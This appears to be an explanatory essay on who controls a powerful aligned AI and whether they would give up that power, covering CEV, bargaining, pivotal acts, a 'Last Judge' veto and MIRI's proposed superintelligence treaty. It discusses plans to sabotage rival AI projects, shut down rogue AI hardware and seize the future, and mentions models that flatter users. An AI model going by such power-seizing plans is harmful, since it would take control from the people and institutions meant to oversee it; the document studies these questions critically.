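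The defender had better reasons for optimism. People will probably agree about slavery after reflection, and they need a common answer on it more than they do on ice cream. The defender also expected a Catholic and a utilitarian to end up closer than their doctrines suggest, believing that Catholicism is false and wouldn't survive reflection, though a Catholic would dispute this. The universe is also big enough for people to live in very different ways. However, a commenter on Arbital had pointed out that many people also care about what happens in the world at large. Their wishes for the world conflict even when resources are plentiful, because resources used to fulfill one wish can't be used for another.

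### Forethought's case against convergence

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, examines this hope in more detail. They call it "WAM-convergence", short for widespread, accurate and motivational convergence. It means that, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to understand correctly what makes the future good and would be significantly motivated to pursue it. They must want the good whatever it turns out to be, so someone who would keep fighting poverty even after learning that something else was better would not qualify.

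If WAM-convergence is likely, even a global dictator has a good chance of creating a mostly great future, because he will work out what is good and then want it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is unlikely, but a surprising number of people who read their drafts believed it.

People agree about a lot today, but largely about things that are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only the satisfaction of preferences can both favor good health. But with enough technology, the first might create uniform bliss with hardly any preferences in it, which the second would consider almost worthless. Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and views that are close now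 could end up very far apart after much more of it.

Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but people might not take their advice. Politicians, for example, choose advisers who broadly share their outlook. Similarly, you might still buy your partner a birthday present even if an AI told you that, after countless years of reflection, you would no longer give your partner's interests any special weight.

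The essay's main argument is that if objective moral truths exist, they may seem so alien that nobody wants to act on them. If they don't exist, people with different starting points have little reason to end up with the same view. Two people might both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and still disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. MacAskill and Moorhouse call such open questions "free parameters". Reflection has free parameters too, such as how much weight to give an intuition when it conflicts with a simple theory. The critic of Soares's post had made much the same point about ways of extrapolating a single person.

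Forethought sets a higher standard than Soares needs, though. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether people would achieve most of the value the future could have, and they believe only a narrow range of futures does. Soares mainly wants to avoid forcing one person's or one era's morality on everybody else. Even the critic thought many versions of CEV might be about equally good, in which case most free parameters are harmless. But if the range of good futures is as narrow as MacAskill and Moorhouse think, people who reflect differently could each see the other's ideal future as a near-total loss.

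### Bargaining instead of agreement

MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in trade. Perhaps as few as one in a million people would need to reach the right view, if they could bargain with the rest. Most people might want a comfortable utopia of a familiar kind, which would fit within the Milky Way. A minority who want as much total happiness as possible could then have the other galaxies, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He now says 5–10%, partly because of the arguments in this essay.

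Trade works less well between groups that want as many resources as possible for incompatible purposes. Two groups that worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist. Threats are a more serious problem. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless people who do care hand over resources. Anyone who can credibly threaten to build a hell has an advantage similar to that of Cederborg's 1%, who sincerely want one.

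The rules also affect who gains. Under majority rule, a majority could ban something it has little use for but a minority treasures. The result also depends on when the bargaining happens, because people who are already very rich want different things from a deal. Forethought adds that if only a few people hold power, the correct moral view is less likely to have anyone to bargain for it. So bargaining makes agreement less necessary, but it also weakens the claim by Soares's colleagues that it shouldn't matter who does the job.

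### An open future may contain torture

MacAskill and Moorhouse want to prevent threats like these even at some sacrifice, and preventing them means ruling out certain futures. This returns to quinn's dilemma, that leaving the future free also allows it to contain torture.

Bargaining would help, since few people are likely to want torture much, and those who strongly oppose it could offer them something else in exchange. According to Arbital, a determined minority would probably protect animals in a similar way. But the victims may have no say. People slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, according to Forethought, and chickens can't bargain. Developers could also design digital minds that never complain about their servitude.

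Soares's objection to "unduly" shaping the future seems to leave room for a small exception such as a permanent ban on torture. Letting later generations repeal the ban would leave torture possible, but forbidding repeal would make today's understanding of suffering permanent, including any mistakes about which beings can suffer. One compromise is to make the ban very hard to repeal but easier to extend to beings that people had overlooked. A determined majority could then stretch the meaning of "suffering" until the ban covered having children. The ban would still impose one of today's values on the future, but it would be worth imposing because a person whom it wrongly stops from hurting others loses much less than a victim it fails to protect.

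## Whether those who hold the power would give it up

A procedure for deciding the future is useful only if the people who control the first powerful AI are willing to run it. Soares expects they would be. Solving alignment well enough to end the danger, without killing everyone, takes more competence and sanity than most people show today, and he thinks people with those qualities will also tend to see the moral hazard and want to defuse it. He also expects people able to save the world to realize that most people would do worse by their own standards if they locked in their present morals. All the serious alignment researchers he knew of were already trying to avoid leaving their fingerprints on the future. He admits that a cynic could explain this away, but says a cynic wouldn't have predicted it.

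### Whether skill goes with restraint

Even if skill and restraint are linked, the link may be too weak to rely on. Suppose one of ten AI projects would give up its power, and it is three times as likely as each of the others to solve alignment first. The chance that the winner would give up its power is then 3/(3 + 9), or 25%.

Soares's point about people's own standards is stronger. Alignment researchers spend years studying how a goal that sounds fine can go badly wrong, which should make them less willing to stake the future on their own moral code. But fear of error is only a reason to wait, and a cautious ruler could stay in charge while an AI extrapolated only her wishes.

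The researchers' attitudes in 2022 are weaker evidence, because none of them had the power they hoped to hand over. Their work is some evidence, since working out methods for a handover takes more effort than praising the idea, but it can't show how they would behave once they had the power.

A commenter on Soares's post argued that a team of highly moral scientists probably wouldn't get to make the final decisions, because other people would have a strong incentive to seize or steal the technology during development. The commenter added that hardware that lets good people carry out a pivotal act would work just as well for bad people.

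The most serious gap in Soares's case is that it concerns the people who solve alignment, but a company's owners, a government or a thief could take control of the solution without the wisdom that produced it. Solving alignment could make seizing control more rewarding, since an AI that reliably pursues its operators' goals is more useful to whoever replaces them.

### Seizing power with good intentions

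The same commenter agreed that control by a small group could be better than many alternatives, and that the group should then hand its power back. But most, and perhaps all, groups that seized power while promising to look after the people they ruled have abused it horribly. People are very good at persuading themselves that they are the good guys. The commenter knew of no person or group who could be trusted to give up absolute power.

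Leaders have occasionally given up power, as George Washington did when he resigned his command in 1783. But Washington depended on soldiers and politicians who could have turned against him. A ruler who uses AI to enforce her orders needs much less cooperation from other people, so she has fewer reasons to step down.

Refusing power doesn't guarantee a better result, though. Another commenter imagined a case in which, if you don't build an aligned AI, Joe Bloggs builds one ten years later and imposes his whims on humanity forever.

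Even a group that sincerely meant to give up power could start a war. According to the first commenter, the smallest pivotal act Yudkowsky has described would be an act of war against any country it affected. The commenter thought that a government that understood the plan and took it seriously would at least detain the people involved, and that using nuclear weapons would be warranted if the group were close to succeeding. The group's promise to step down wouldn't help, because nobody outside the group could check it.

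The commenter's last complaint was that Soares presents a unilateral act as the only realistic way to save humanity, which discourages researchers who admire him from looking for others. This is partly unfair, since in a footnote he endorses more modest efforts at coordination and says they may well succeed. But in the main text Soares says he believes a small group will have to "flip the gameboard" if humanity is to survive, and readers are more likely to remember that than the footnote. A defender of Soares worried that some people who find the case for a pivotal act reasonable oppose it anyway to make their other arguments seem more acceptable, which helps ensure that such an act never wins support.

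### What planning a pivotal act does to the planners

Six months earlier, Critch had argued in *Pivotal act intentions* that merely planning to shut down every other AGI project does harm. The methods he had in mind included hacking competitors to destroy their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, running mass media campaigns against them, and threatening them.

A lab with such a plan has to hire people who will at least tolerate it. Critch expects them to distrust other institutions and, as the team grows, each other. If they get a powerful tool, they will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves. Competitors will hear about the plan from departing staff, fear for their own safety and race harder. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he adds that the lab's chief executive would also have reason to worry, because an employee willing to violate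 other people's boundaries for the greater good might leave with the AGI on a thumb drive and use it against the company.

Recruiting people for a pivotal act undermines Soares's optimism about who will solve alignment. The technical difficulty may select for careful people, but the recruiting selects for people prepared to override everyone else, and they seem less likely to give up that power afterwards.

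Critch accepts that a safe AGI project can't let reckless ones continue, but he denies that it must stop them itself. He thinks any company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it reaches AGI. It can show these to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and they could then help to regulate AI. He also thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, but he doesn't want AGI labs to plan this. A commenter replied that calling this the United Nations' job does little good if you can't persuade the United Nations to care.

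Critch proposed an "AI immune system" as an example of a result that many institutions could produce together. It would make the whole internet much more secure and use a network of pulse emitters to shut down any equipment that seemed to be running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked how the "world global dictatorship" operating the emitters would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He said he had used "burn all GPUs" (the chips that train AI) as his own example to be frank about how scary such plans are.

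Dividing the work among many institutions affects whether anyone can keep the power afterwards, though Yudkowsky is right that it doesn't make the surveillance any less intrusive. If one state runs the emitters, another makes them and a third can switch them off, no single group has to be trusted to give everything up.

### Whether an agreement could come in time

Belfield and Bensinger discussed under the post whether governments could act fast enough. Bensinger based his guess of one to five years on the game of Go. In less than a year, AI went from being unable to beat any human professional in a standard game to a point where no human could beat the best AI. He expected something similar in science, whereas he thought most hopes for governance needed about fifty years for governments to live with human-level AI, see it cause disasters, react badly, notice their mistakes and build a consensus.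 He also pointed out that no government was a major player in AI research.

Belfield thought fifty years was too pessimistic. Besides the nuclear and biological weapons agreements of 1972, he cited New START, a US–Russian nuclear treaty that took about two years. The talks that led to the 1972 nuclear agreement might have succeeded sooner if the Soviet Union hadn't invaded Czechoslovakia the day before they were due to start in 1968. He wasn't troubled by the lead of private companies, because major states direct the biggest cyberattacks even though private developers do much of the work on cyberattacks. He wanted those states to reach an agreement first, then stop the technology from spreading to others, and then regulate companies and individuals.

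Bensinger counts from when AI matches top scientists, while Belfield mostly counts from when governments begin to negotiate. An agreement that takes five years could therefore still come in time if governments start early enough. Belfield compared 2022 to early 1962, when people had identified the nuclear danger but the Cuban Missile Crisis hadn't yet frightened anyone into acting. By that comparison, agreements like those of 1972 would come around 2032.

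### Looking at the result

Suppose the people in power do intend to hand over the future, and have built a CEV system to work out what humanity would want. They still have to decide whether to look at its answer before acting on it.

Arbital illustrates the problem by imagining that the ancient Greeks build a superintelligence. If they look at a simulation of the future it would create, they may be horrified to find no glorious deaths in combat, and override it. If they virtuously refuse to look, they may miss a fatal mistake in their program, and the AI turns their world into paperclips. Looking could also be dangerous, because the simulated future might contain things that can take over a viewer's mind.

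In 2004 Yudkowsky asked whether the past should have a veto over the future. Many Americans of 1800 would have been appalled by the America of 2000, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He thought something about a good future was guaranteed to horrify people today, so their horror is poor evidence that the AI has made a mistake. But he didn't want to trust the AI blindly either. His general rule was to trust nothing until you see that it works better than you do.

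His possible compromise is a "Last Judge", someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who looks at the outcome and returns a single bit, 1 to proceed or 0 to stop. Arbital adds that if the answer is 0, the programmers must learn nothing else. For example, the judge might sit in a room with explosives that a 0 would set off. This would also discourage the judge from rejecting a future merely because it was unfamiliar.

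Yudkowsky summed up his rule as "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." The programmers may refuse to start a future they want no part in, but they may not adjust it to their taste. If they could keep rejecting results and trying new procedures until they got one they liked, the off switch would become a steering wheel, so he suggested a limit of about three tries. He thought a team that needed more was incompetent, even if it saved the human species. Choosing among *n* results gives the programmers log₂ *n* bits of influence, or about 1.6 bits for three results and 4 for sixteen.

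The single bit limits the judge's power but doesn't make the judge wise. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a future that gives infants private universes, where they develop into something other than human beings. The judge sees weeping parents, reads sophisticated moral arguments for the policy, and has to decide whether to shut down the AI. Yudkowsky said that if he wrote down ten such questions, he wouldn't get ten right answers. The procedure also doesn't force anyone to obey the judge, so it helps people who already want to resist temptation but does little to stop those who don't.

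### If humanity's wishes are cruel

The temptation to override is strongest when the override seems morally right. Arbital's staged check covers the case where humanity would accept slavery even after extrapolation. It gives the project's founders a veto, followed by a second attempt that leaves out the callous parts of people. The usual reasons for giving up power don't work in this case, because fairness to the majority conflicts with fairness to its victims, and the founders can't defer to humanity as wiser than they are if its considered judgement endorses slavery.

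Because the founders' extrapolated selves cast the vote, their present selves don't need to see the result. Two further rules make the vote harder to manipulate:

- The AI extrapolates everyone as if no check existed, so that the prospect of a veto can't change what they want.
- The founders' extrapolated selves must vote without considering whether the second attempt would suit them better. They may reject only a future that is too horrible to allow.

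Arbital calls the second attempt poetic justice, because someone who thinks it is fine to act without regard for others can hardly complain when others leave that part of him out.

Yudkowsky was more reluctant in 2004. He admitted that a selfish 80% might vote to disenfranchise a kind 20%, but thought that tinkering with CEV to prevent this might rule out something wiser than the programmers understood. He wouldn't write a bill of rights into it because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. Arbital's version is a reasonable improvement on letting a team choose its second try after the first fails, since the founders must commit to the alternative before they know whom it will exclude. But it still depends on the founders being kinder than everyone else, and people who seize power have generally believed they were.

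### What Soares recommends now

Soares no longer asks AI developers to prepare to save the world. MIRI changed its strategy in 2023 and now tries to persuade major governments to halt progress toward AI that is smarter than people. Soares argued for an international ban on research toward superintelligence in the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), a podcast interview about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, Bateman and Soares (2025) discussed how the United States, China and other countries should join to stop this research.

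The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would ban superintelligence and create an international agency to enforce the ban. The commentary advises against smaller first steps that let AI research continue, on the grounds that the situation is already out of control. MIRI's technical governance team published a more developed version in November 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), it would ban any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations, although about 30 models had already used more than ten times that by 2025. Owners would have to move any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100s (worth roughly $500,000) into monitored facilities.

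In practice, this replaces the 2022 premise that preventing catastrophe falls to whoever is in a position to do it. Under the treaty, that job belongs to governments, and developers have to stop. The order of his original plan stays the same, though, because MIRI wants the halt to give the world "breathing room" for safety research and better coordination before anyone builds superhuman minds.

Soares's pessimism about alignment explains much of the change. In 2022 he reported researchers' view that it shouldn't matter who does the job, because anyone who did it correctly would reach a similar result. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, also on the book's website, says it doesn't matter whether good or bad people build superintelligence, because neither could control it. A footnote in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* reports that Soares and Yudkowsky think humanity should pursue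 human cognitive enhancement rather than attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability. If they are right, nobody is close to having the power that Soares wanted people to give up. But after a successful halt, somebody might eventually build an aligned superintelligence and again face the question of whether to share control.

The treaty would also give some people new power. In the version on the book's website, the agency's Executive Council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. In MIRI's later version, the council starts with only the United States and China and must act unanimously. Neither country can use it to impose a future on the other, so the plan depends more on their rivalry than on their good intentions. But either could block fundamental changes to the treaty, and so keep the ban in place after the reason for it had gone.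 A country can leave with 12 months' notice, during which the council may take steps to make sure the departing country can't pursue superintelligence.

The treaty also does not remove the risk of war. As a last resort, it allows countries to launch targeted cyber and military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. The attacking countries must explain their reasons publicly, limit harm to others and submit to council review. That is more accountable than a secret attack by a private lab, but the country under attack might see little difference.

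MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt all this at once. It suggests that the United States and China begin by promising not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and then share information and test ways to verify limits on training. It also thinks a crisis or near miss could suddenly create the political will, much as Belfield expected an AI version of the Cuban Missile Crisis to do.

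### Today's models

Max H, a LessWrong user, argued in July 2026 that people apply the rule against leaving fingerprints on the future too widely. Max H thinks it applies to researchers only when they are deliberately building or shaping a superintelligence that will take control of the future. Some work at the leading AI companies meets that description, but most AI research, safety advocacy and product development doesn't.

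Max H doesn't want anyone to push toward superintelligence, but thinks that if companies keep releasing models anyway, they should give them a definite political philosophy instead of making them accommodate every view. Max H would choose classical liberalism, and guesses that it would be easier to combine with other qualities people want in a model than, for example, socialism. A model that entertains every political philosophy, including foolish ones, might be more likely to flatter its users, hedge too much and contradict itself in other areas.

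The narrow reading fits Soares's post, which is about people who can determine the long-term future. A chatbot with political opinions doesn't stop later generations from changing theirs, and users can switch to another chatbot. Classical liberalism also leaves people fairly free to choose how they live, so it would restrict the future less than most alternatives.

But it may be hard to tell in advance whether a system will be a product or a successor to humanity. If companies use today's models to help design and train later ones, a philosophy they choose for a chatbot could end up in a system with much more power. A handful of companies would also be making that choice without the consent of the people who use their models. A company could reasonably train a model to be honest and consistent about politics without making it a committed liberal, and Max H only guesses that these traits go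 together with liberalism.
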